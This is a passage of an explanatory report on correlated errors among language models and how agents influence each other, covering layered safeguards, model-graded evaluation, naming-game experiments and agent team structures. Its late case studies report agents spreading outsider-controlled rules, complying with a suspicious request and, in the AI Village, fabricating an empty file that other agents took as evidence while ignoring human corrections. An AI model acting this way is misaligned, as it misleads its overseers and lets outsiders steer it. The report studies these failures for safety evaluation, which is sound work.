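Two larger studies support Ross and colleagues' claim that more capable models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. Here too, each model appears in many pairs, but with 349 models, a single model is much less likely to account for the pattern.

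*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It compared models of similar ability from different developers and subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain the trend.

Both studies show that shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. A grader tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family graded a small Qwen model above a large Llama model, marking 71% of the small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which needed no judge, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

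Kim and colleagues also studied the effect of separate organisations relying on similar models. They simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent and random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With the language models, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates, but when a model misjudges someone, applying to another firm may not help much.

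Joint failures can become rarer even as correlation rises, because better models also fail less often. By the earlier formula for correlation, two models that each fail with probability p both fail with probability p² + rp(1 − p). Suppose a new generation of models cuts p from 20% to 5% while r doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance that both fail drops from 8.8% to 3.1%, but a second model would now catch only 38% of the first one's failures, compared with 56% before. Adding another checker therefore helps less with the new models.

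### When a second checker helps

Many safety plans rely on several layers of protection, each meant to catch what the others miss. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten safeguards fail together is one in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 10%, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

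Even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk of complete failure. If one condition defeats all ten safeguards and arises 1% of the time, the probability of complete failure is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times the probability if the safeguards were independent. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. They argue that researchers should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one whose weaknesses overlap with the rest.

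An unreliable checker can still be very useful if its mistakes differ from those of the person it checks. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this point to criticize a laboratory safety test that treated models as unsafe if they spotted fewer than 70% of hazards. Suppose a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards (20% × 30%) get past both.

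Radpour's calculation assumes independence, but a checker can help without it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With a correlation of 0.3, 11.5% of hazards get past both the researcher and the assistant, which is still much better than the 20% that the researcher would miss working alone. The pair can never do worse than the researcher alone, as long as the researcher acts on the assistant's warnings and stays as careful as before.

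People may become less careful, however, when they know that an AI system is also checking. According to Radpour, the most dangerous situation is when people accept wrong AI output uncritically. If the researcher relied on the assistant and spotted only 50% of hazards, both would miss 15% of hazards if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss about 22%, which is more than the researcher would miss without an assistant. An evaluator therefore has to measure both how the errors overlap and whether the assistant changes how the person behaves.

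The common remedy of choosing a checker from a different model family may have little effect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to extract each model's verdict. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The first term in the formula, which depends only on the error rates, was about as large as the second, so a modest drop in correlation made little difference. Accuracy mattered more, since the probes' verdicts were at least as correlated as the models' written answers but more accurate,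 and their rate of shared errors was 9.1% instead of 13.3%.

Chen likewise found that diversity helps only among models of similar quality. Combining three answers from different models of about equal accuracy beat combining three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On harder questions, majority votes among models of unequal quality scored an average of 10 points below the best model alone, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

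The gains can be larger in programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The paper also cautions that different vendors often train on overlapping data and build on the same base models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

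The surest way to find out is to compare the checkers' errors on the task they will perform, but this requires knowing the right answers. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues propose showing both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared error. In the models' written answers, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. It missed those in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because without the right answers, these cases look the same as cases where both models are correct.

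## What happens when models respond to each other's outputs?

Contact between agents can correlate their behaviour, as shared weights or shared news can, but it can also change how each agent behaves. The naming game, in which agents try to choose the same word as their partner, shows both effects and how they depend on the number of agents. In a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Flint and colleagues studied this game in populations of two to about 10,000 agents.

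### The rules

At each step, a program draws two agents at random from the population. Each agent picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what its partner picked. Agents start with empty memories and remember their last five interactions, including both words and the points they gained or lost. A round consists of as many interactions as there are agents. The simulation stops when at least 98% of the interactions in the last three rounds were matches, or after 1,000 rounds.

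A language model chooses each agent's word. Its prompt contains the rules, the agent's memory and a question about which word "Player 1" should play. The prompt describes a 100-round game with a single partner, without reference to a population, so the choices of up to five different agents appear as the history of one partner. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the whole population.

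Populations of models can still reach agreement. In the experiment that led to this study, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had 24 agents choose among ten letters. It tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model except the oldest Llama, the population settled on one letter by about the 15th round.

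### A preference that appears with memory

Flint Ashery and colleagues then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable preference on its first choice, with nothing in memory. But populations of each model agreed on M more often than on Q.

To find out where this preference came from, they looked at what one model, Llama 3.1, chose after each possible history. After one interaction, it was still neutral on average, choosing M 48.7% of the time, but after two, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The table shows the eight most likely histories at that point. "M–Q" means that the agent chose M and its partner chose Q.

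| History | Chooses M | Same history with letters swapped | Chooses M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 54.9% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 15.9% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 1.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.4% |

If the model treated the two letters alike, the percentages in each row would add up to 100%. In the first row they add up to 139.7%, and this row accounts for nearly four fifths of the overall bias towards M. In both of the row's histories, the agent and its partner have just failed to match twice, swapping letters in between. An agent with an empty memory has no such history, so a test of its first choice cannot detect the preference.

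The model's weights stay the same throughout the game, and so does its response to any given history. Only the mix of histories changes. Let xₖ be the fraction of agents with memory k, and q(k) the chance that the model chooses M when it has that memory. An agent drawn at random then chooses M with probability

P(M) = Σₖ xₖ q(k).

When an evaluator tests a new agent on its own, its memory is always empty, so the test measures only one of these terms. In a population, agents fill each other's memories, which changes the fractions xₖ and therefore the marginal distribution.

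A few agents can cause such a change in all the others. Flint Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. With Llama 3, one agent in 48, about 2%, could be enough to convert everyone else. With Llama 2, it could take as many as 67% of the agents.

### From one model to thousands of agents

Running a language model for every choice in a population of thousands would take a lot of computation, so Flint and colleagues measured the model's responses in advance. For each of the 1,365 possible memories, they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words at the point where it gives its answer. The simulated agents then drew their words from these stored probabilities.

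They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, all from 2024 or early 2025. Every agent in a population used the same model. The eleven word pairs included "her" and "his", "Black" and "White", "old" and "young", and "short" and "tall".

The shortcut works only if the stored probabilities match the models' actual answers. In their 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues checked this for Phi-4 with "his" and "her" and a shorter memory of three interactions. They generated 1,000 answers for each of the 64 possible full memories. The answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities for four memories, when about three would be expected to do so by chance. They also ran some smaller populations with live models, and the results agreed closely with the simulations. This check is weaker because each live result came from only 50 populations, or 20 for Llama.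 The standard error can be as large as 7 percentage points, or 11 for Llama, which could hide a moderate discrepancy.

### Bias amplified, created and reversed

In populations of 24, Flint and colleagues compared agents' first choices with the words on which the populations agreed. They found three kinds of difference, and GPT-4o and Llama each showed all three:

- **Amplified:** Agents slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American", and populations agreed on "Mexican" more often than this preference would suggest.
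- **Created:** Agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations agreed on "African" more often.
- **Reversed:** Agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations agreed on "gay" more often.

In the standard mathematical version of the naming game, where each agent has a fixed bias, interaction can only amplify that bias. Flint and colleagues attribute the other two effects to the way language models use their memories. The models' first choices therefore predict the outcome poorly. When the options were "her" and "his", the four models' first choices were nearly identical, but Qwen and Phi-4 populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

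The number of agents matters just as much. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the probability of agreeing on "African" was 0.599 with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. With every model and word pair, the favoured word won more often as the population grew, until every population that reached agreement chose it. This took two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

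A test on a small population can therefore give the wrong answer for a larger one. Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in populations of six or more, so an evaluator who tested populations of five would have missed the reversal. Populations of 24 GPT-4o agents showed only mild collective bias on most pairs.

Large Llama populations often failed to agree on either "less" or "more", or on either "old" or "young", and a few small Qwen populations failed to agree on either "husband" or "wife".

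### The equation for a large population

Flint and colleagues explain the results for large populations with a mean-field equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

- xₖ is the fraction of agents with memory k, and dxₖ/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- −xₖ accounts for agents that leave memory k. Every interaction adds an entry to an agent's memory, so any agent that interacts gives up its current memory. (If the new one happens to be identical, the next term adds the agent back.)
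- xᵢ xⱼ is the chance that an interaction brings together an agent with memory i and a partner with memory j.
- Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then ends up with memory k. The stored probabilities determine it. If the agent chooses the first word with probability 0.9 and its partner does so with probability 0.4, for example, both choose it 36% of the time. The agent then adds this match to its memory and drops the oldest entry.
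- The double sum adds up every pair of memories that could lead to memory k.

Comparing the product xᵢ xⱼ with Boltzmann's f(v) f(v₁) is an interpretation. Flint and colleagues themselves derive the equation by treating memories as chemical species that react when they meet.

The game's program draws every pair at random, so when the population's fractions are known, their product is correct to within about 1/N, where N is the number of agents. In a gas, the product is accurate for a different reason.

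The product can be wrong when the fractions differ from one simulation to the next. Among populations of three GPT-4o agents, 59.9% end up agreeing on "African" and the rest on "White". With these averages, the product predicts that the two agents will choose different words in 2 × 0.599 × 0.401 = 48% of interactions. They almost never do, because each population has already agreed on one word. The equation works for large populations because all of them have nearly the same fractions at any given time.

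For most models and word pairs, the equation has two resting points, one for agreement on each word. Agreement is stable if a few deviating choices die out instead of spreading. According to the preprint, agreement on either word is stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large GPT-4o population that started out agreeing on "White" would therefore keep agreeing on it. But a population that starts with empty memories always follows nearly the same path and ends up agreeing on "African". With Llama, agreement on "straight" is unstable, so even a large population that had agreed on it would drift away.

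### Why larger populations are more predictable

An agent's last five interactions involve at most five different partners, so the chance that its next partner is one of them is at most 5/(N − 1). That limit is 22% with 24 agents and 0.5% with 1,000. With three agents, the chance is about 97%. Agents therefore keep reacting to their own recent choices in small groups but rarely do so directly in large ones.

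Large populations are so predictable partly because repeat meetings are rare and partly because random fluctuations shrink as the population grows. If each agent's first choice is like a fair coin toss, the share choosing "African" has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points among three agents but only 1.6 points among 1,000. Chance early choices can therefore lead a small population to settle on either word, while in a large one the early choices are almost evenly split and the models' slight asymmetries decide the outcome.

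Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, works out how luck and bias compete in a simpler naming game, where one agent speaks, another listens and nobody earns points. If N agents exchange one label at a time, the probability that the favoured label wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α)),

where h measures the bias and α measures how far a listener moves towards each label it hears. Suppose listeners move a fifth of the way (α = 0.2), and the bias is so slight that an otherwise undecided agent says the favoured label 50.25% of the time (h = 0.01). That label then wins 60% of the time with 8 agents, 98% of the time with 80 and practically always with 800. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied among populations of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in populations of 800.

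As in other mean-field populations, each agent also has only a small influence on the whole. Separate pasts, which explain why molecules in a thin gas are independent, matter less here. Two agents may never have met, but each one's choices depend on its earlier partners, whose choices depended on theirs. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how such chains correlate the agents' vocabularies in the classical naming game before the population agrees. The population couldn't reach agreement if influence didn't spread this way.

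### When low correlation is misleading

If a population of GPT-4o agents has agreed on a word, any two of its agents end on the same one. The table compares how often two agents in the same population both end on "African", over many repeated simulations, with the product of their separate probabilities of doing so.

| Agents in population | One agent ends on "African" | Both do | Product of the two marginals |
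|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 51.8% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 3 agents, the final choices are perfectly correlated, so multiplying the marginals gives a badly wrong joint distribution. The marginal shifts only moderately, from about 50% for an agent tested alone to 59.9%. With 1,000 agents, every agent ends on "African", although each was neutral when tested alone. The joint distribution does factorise in this case, because an outcome that never varies is independent of everything else.

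The main error in the small population is to assume that deployed agents are independent, whereas in the large population it is to assume that they behave as they did in the test. An evaluator who looked only for correlations among the 1,000 agents would find none and might wrongly conclude that the single-agent test still applied.

This can also happen when agents' answers continue to vary. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed one agent at a time the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. The probability that an agent chose opinion A closely followed

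P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, β measures conformity, h measures the model's own bias, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The population comes to rest when the agents' answers reproduce the m that they see, which means that m = tanh(β(m + h)).

When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time. But a large population can settle into a state where either 98.7% or 3.5% of agents support A, depending on where it started. In the 3.5% state, different agents dissent at different times, and their answers are nearly independent, as propagation of chaos would suggest. The chance that two particular agents both support A is therefore about 3.5% squared, and using the 60% from the even-split test instead gives an answer about 300 times too high.

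De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For about 60% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% with GPT-5 mini, the fitted values allow a population to keep the opinion that the model is biased against. Temporary pressure can also move a population to that opinion. In one experiment with Google's Gemma 3, a population of 50 agents was joined by 35 others that never changed their opinion. The population switched to their opinion and kept it after they left.

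### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the eleven-pair experiment on the newest models, though several have tested newer ones in related games. Tanaka found that random drift shrinks as the population grows in Claude Haiku 4.5, much as it does in GPT-4o. That comparison used meaningless labels, so it did not test whether biases reverse.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026, *Who Is the Influencer?*) mixed models of different strengths in one population, using more recent models that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the 24 agents could remember 20 labels and started with its memory full of the label assigned to its model. In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models from the same family competed, the stronger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the family. When three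 models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, with no clear leader.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute the stronger models' influence to how they use their memories. A strong model repeats the majority label in its memory more often than that label's share of the memory, so it is slower to give up its own label. As a result, a weaker agent's output depends on which models it works with. An evaluator who tested the weaker agent only among copies of itself would miss this effect.

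### What the naming game leaves out

Flint and colleagues acknowledge that they studied populations of a single model, and the mixed populations show that this restriction matters. They also made every pair of agents equally likely to meet, which is true of few real systems. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) applies their stored probabilities to agents on networks.

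The bias Flint and colleagues measured is a gap between what agents choose alone and what they choose together, and neither word in a pair is the right answer. They stress that this bias is not the same as misalignment with human values. "Misalignment" in De Marzo and colleagues' title similarly means a departure from the model's own leaning, and their opinion pairs include cats and dogs. Neither study shows that contact makes well-behaved agents dangerous. Flint and colleagues conclude only that nobody can assume, without testing, that group size has no effect on behaviour such as collusion or deception.

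Another objection is that the payoffs reward agents for coordinating. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that agreement in such games follows largely from the payoffs, so it reveals little about the conventions that models would form without them. This limits what the game can show about models' own goals. But agents also agreed in the experiments of Tanaka, Minegishi and De Marzo, where matching earned them nothing.

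The results may depend more on how the prompt presents the task. Larger populations still became more predictable when Flint and colleagues varied the payoffs, the memory length and the randomness of the models' choices, and when they let agents add short justifications to their words. Results from other games are less robust. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Changing only the layout of an agent's description shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point.

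Flint and colleagues also required the models to answer before giving their reasons, so that the reasoning could not influence the choice. De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum where a model allowed it. Many agents now reason at length before they act. Such an agent might notice that its partners' choices are arbitrary, or it might find better reasons to follow them. We cannot tell from these experiments which is more likely.

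## Does it matter which agents interact, and in what order?

In the naming game, a program pairs agents at random, but most working teams of agents have fixed links. For example, a planner may write only to a programmer, and a reviewer may see only the finished code. These links determine whether two agents about to interact already have information in common, and the order of contact determines whose output the others read first.

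### Counting cycles in a team of ten

The formula that counts recollisions in a gas (edges minus vertices plus connected components) also works for teams, with agents as the vertices and exchanges between them as the edges. If every linked pair has one exchange, a team of ten gives these counts:

| Shape | Who exchanges information | Exchanges | Independent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent with the next | 9 | 0 |
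| Tree | Each agent with one superior, except the agent at the top | 9 | 0 |
| Ring | As in a chain, and the last agent with the first | 10 | 1 |
| Star with an outer ring | A central agent with all nine others, and each of those with two neighbours | 18 | 9 |
| Fully connected | Every pair | 45 | 36 |

*Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how information leaks between agents, includes all of these shapes. When the count is zero, every exchange is between two agents with no shared history. In a fully connected team of ten, only nine of the 45 exchanges can be like this, because it takes exactly nine to join ten separate agents into one group. The other 36 are between agents that earlier exchanges already link.

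Two agents on a cycle of interactions may still have no information in common when they meet, because an agent can pass on only what it already has. Suppose ten agents are numbered 1 to 10 around a ring, and each meets its two neighbours. If 1 meets 2, then 2 meets 3, and so on around the ring, 10 may already have information from 1 when they meet. But if 1 first meets 2, 3 meets 4, and so on up to 9 and 10, and only then do the remaining neighbours meet, 10 has information only from 9 when it meets 1, and 1 has information only from 2. Both orders produce the same cycle, so we can conclude from a cycle only that two agents may have information in common.

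The table is also limited to one exchange per pair. Every further exchange within a connected team adds a cycle. A coordinator that gives tasks to nine workers and later reads their results has 18 exchanges and nine cycles, even though the team looks like a simple star. A shared workspace can also add hidden links. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes that agents in a star with few links may still be exposed to everything if they all work in the same environment.

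Having few links between agents can make a team perform worse. In the same paper's tests, teams of 4 to 100 agents could talk only to their direct neighbours, and only the fully connected teams reached consensus consistently. Every team had enough rounds for information to cross its network twice, so lack of time does not explain the difference.

### How an error passes down a chain

A team without cycles can still fail together. Suppose ten agents work in a chain, and each would be wrong with probability p if it worked alone. Every agent after the first copies the previous agent's answer with probability c, and otherwise works independently. Each agent's own error rate is still p, but the chance that all ten are wrong is

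p × [c + (1 − c)p]⁹.

If each agent has a 10% chance of being wrong and the agents copy half the time, all ten are wrong about 0.05% of the time. If they copy 90% of the time, all ten are wrong 4.3% of the time. If the agents were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in 10 billion.

Each agent in the chain is independent of the previous one until it reads that agent's answer, so the chain meets Boltzmann's condition. But multiplying failure rates also requires each agent to remain independent after it reads the answer, and the absence of cycles does not guarantee that.

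Early errors do persist in practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study by Barrak of a team in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

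Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured how much dependence different arrangements create. They used small open models from four families and estimated how often pairs of agents succeeded or failed together on similar questions. Without any contact, agents from different families with different roles already had a correlation of about 0.35. Contact raised it by the following amounts:

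| Arrangement | Added correlation |
|---|---|
| Hub and spokes | 0.01 |
| Tree | 0.07 |
| Debate | 0.12 |
| Chain | 0.18 |

The chain added more dependence than the debate, even though many agents in the debate read each other's answers. Later agents in this chain also saw many of the earlier answers, not only the last one. If each of ten agents reads everything that came before, there are 45 readings and 36 cycles, as in a fully connected team. Evaluators therefore need to check what each agent actually reads, because developers use the word "chain" for very different arrangements.

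These estimates are rough because each agent appears in many of the 4,325 pairs. Sharing a model family appeared to add 0.10, but this figure is particularly doubtful because removing that factor hardly changed how well the analysis fitted the data.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether contact changed individual agents. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, 32% of the agents that were right when working alone were wrong in the chain, while 9% of those that had been wrong became right. Their figures imply that agents working alone were right only about a fifth of the time, so the two changes nearly cancelled out and average accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have missed almost all of this switching. The chain did not cause all of it, since 23% of the agents that had been right also became wrong in the hub-and-spoke arrangement,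 where the outer agents could not see each other.

On school mathematics problems, the chain did much more good than harm. Only 6% of the agents that had been right became wrong, and 55% of those that had been wrong became right.

### Four loan assessors in 24 orders

The May 2026 position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* tested the effect of order. Its agents assessed 5,760 invented loan applications, which covered every combination of a few names, ages, visa statuses, credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. Four copies of one model played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, roles that can be arranged in 24 orders. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

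In the results below, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 points |

With so many applications, chance would explain a difference of only a point or two between two speaking orders. Approval rates tended to be lower when the risk manager spoke first and higher when the data scientist did.

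According to the paper's abstract, more capable models strengthen such effects, but in its results the effect of order persists in larger models at only about a third of the size. The main text gives different ranges from the table, about 28 points for the small model and 14 for large ones, but these also shrink with model size. One small model and two large ones are too few to establish a trend. Qwen's full range could be wider, because 16 of its orders were never tried. The paper also lists a Mistral model but reports no results for it. All three models in the table date from 2024.

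The evidence for a stronger effect comes from how often the agents agreed. With the small model, agents agreed about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected 20% of errors. With the large models, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Deference could therefore grow with scale even while the range of outcomes shrinks, if agents in different roles also start out with more similar opinions when they run on larger models.

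The first agent sees only the application, so it decides as it would alone. If the others almost always repeat its decision, the range of about 22 points must come from differences between the roles when they work separately. An evaluator who tested each role alone, and knew both the order and the tendency to defer, could then have predicted the outcome. But the paper also states, without giving figures, that the roles' separate approval rates were much closer together, which is hard to reconcile with the other agents almost always repeating the first one's decision.

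The paper also tested a setup in which all four agents assess each application separately and a fifth agent acts as judge. The four agents can't read each other's work, so their order can't affect their assessments. But the judge still reads their reports in some order, and the paper tested only one such arrangement per model. With the small model, the judge approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those from applicants with low credit scores. With Llama 70B, it approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The near-automatic approvals disappeared in the larger model, which counts against the paper's broader claim that safety does not depend on scale.

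### When agents can answer back

Each loan assessor spoke only once. Order might matter less in a debate with several rounds, because an agent that speaks late has further chances to change the others' minds. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this in *When Order Matters*, using teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three agents answered multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds, reading all earlier messages each time, and the majority answer in the last round counted as the team's answer. The experiment covered ten combinations of models and about 800 questions.

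When the two models would have given different answers alone and the team settled on one of those answers, it chose the stronger model's 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy changed much less, from 66.4% with the stronger model last to 68.8% with it first. Such disagreements made up only about 45% of the questions, and the stronger model was not always right. In either order, the team was more accurate than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%.

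Speaking order affected influence less when the two models were further apart in ability. Xu and colleagues' fitted line puts the advantage of speaking first at about 26 points for the most closely matched models and about 15 for the most unequal. This result is about the gap between teammates, so it does not show whether order matters less when every agent is more capable. The strongest model they tested was Gemini 3 Flash, and neither their study nor the position paper included tests of the leading models of late 2026.

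Speaking first is not always an advantage. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which agents wrote their views independently, then read them all in a chosen order, and the views placed later had more influence. The results may differ because the first speaker in a turn-by-turn debate also shapes what the others write, whereas the order in Zhang's experiment affected only how agents read views that already existed. Evaluators therefore can't correct for order with a general rule such as "the first agent matters most" and have to test the arrangement that the developer plans to deploy.

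### Two weeks with six agents

These experiments tightly control contacts between agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents released into a much less controlled setting in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and lasting memory. Each had its own virtual computer and could edit its memory and operating instructions. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had email accounts and shared channels on the chat service Discord, where agents and people could read the same messages. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

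In one of several cases involving contact between agents, a researcher asked two agents to keep responding to each other. They exchanged messages for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and began designing a system for coordinating their work. In cycle terms, every exchange after their first was a recollision. In an earlier conversation between the same two agents, one mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a twin and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. A test without a shared channel could not have revealed this failure.

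Contact also spread both useful and harmful information. One Claude agent taught another how to download research papers, and the two adapted the method when it failed on the second agent's computer. Elsewhere, an agent adopted a set of rules that an outsider could change, then shared them with another agent without being asked. The outsider could then influence an agent they had never contacted.

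The two Claude agents also showed how contact can create false confirmation. Someone pretending to be their owner warned both agents that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They correctly rejected the message, but both checked it with one of the accounts it called compromised, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. If the warning had been true, both agents would probably have been wrong.

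In another case, contact made an agent safer. A researcher made the same suspicious request to both Claude agents, which ran on the same model. One complied and the other refused. When they later read each other's summaries of recent work, the agent that had refused warned the other, which then said it would refuse such requests in future. Testing the compliant agent before this exchange might have overestimated its later failure rate. Contact can therefore shift an agent's marginal distribution toward safer or less safe behavior.

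These cases don't show how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, and did not aim to estimate failure rates. They found one weakness only after several researchers had looked for it and failed, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The study also had no matching group of isolated agents, so it can't show how much contact raised or lowered the risk.

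People also started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes or at a set time, but these functions often failed during the study. Even after an update, the agents rarely planned work without explicit instructions. More independent agents might interact far more often, or in different ways.

### How deployed agents meet

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents. According to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. Registrations do not measure how much agents interact, because an account may never post, a post may get no reply, and one person may run many accounts.

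A person may have prompted an agent's post. One of the six agents in the study posted on Moltbook about an incident from the day before, after its owner had asked it to summarise the day and post about it. Another agent then put it on a public list of offenders. The two agents affected each other, but a person had started the exchange. Shapira and colleagues do not estimate how much of the site's activity consists of agents responding to agents without such prompting.

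For companies, Reid and colleagues describe what they learned from consulting people in online marketplaces, insurance, finance and firms that sell agents. As of mid-2026, they found that companies often had several agents but rarely designed them to work together. They describe four ways in which agents nonetheless came into contact:

- Agents that work for different employees may use the same documents, calendars or code.
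- A coding assistant may create worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.
- A customer-service system may have one agent pass a query to a specialist agent.
- A customer may send a personal agent to deal with a company's service.

The dependence between agents varies with the type of contact. A single hand-off from one customer-service agent to another forms no cycle, and often only one agent is active at a time. The first agent usually passes on the customer's full original request, so the second can check the facts itself. Coding workers form a cycle with the assistant that created them when they return their results to it. When agents share documents, the company may not know which agents have influenced each other, because one can read what another wrote weeks earlier.

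An incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work side by side, shows how strongly agents can influence each other through this indirect contact. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Asked to look up the list, a Claude agent created an empty file with a fitting name in a shared folder. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents shared this error despite running on models from different companies.

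Personal agents add interactions that a company did not plan. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers becomes a multi-agent system as soon as a customer uses an agent, which the company does not control. They report that such agents are beginning to appear but do not say how many there are.

They base their account of company practice on a few consultations in a fast-changing market, and they did not count contacts between agents. They do cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from agents misunderstanding or failing to inform each other. That share doesn't show how often the systems failed, which could be on one task in ten or one in 10,000.

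## Are the test runs themselves still independent?

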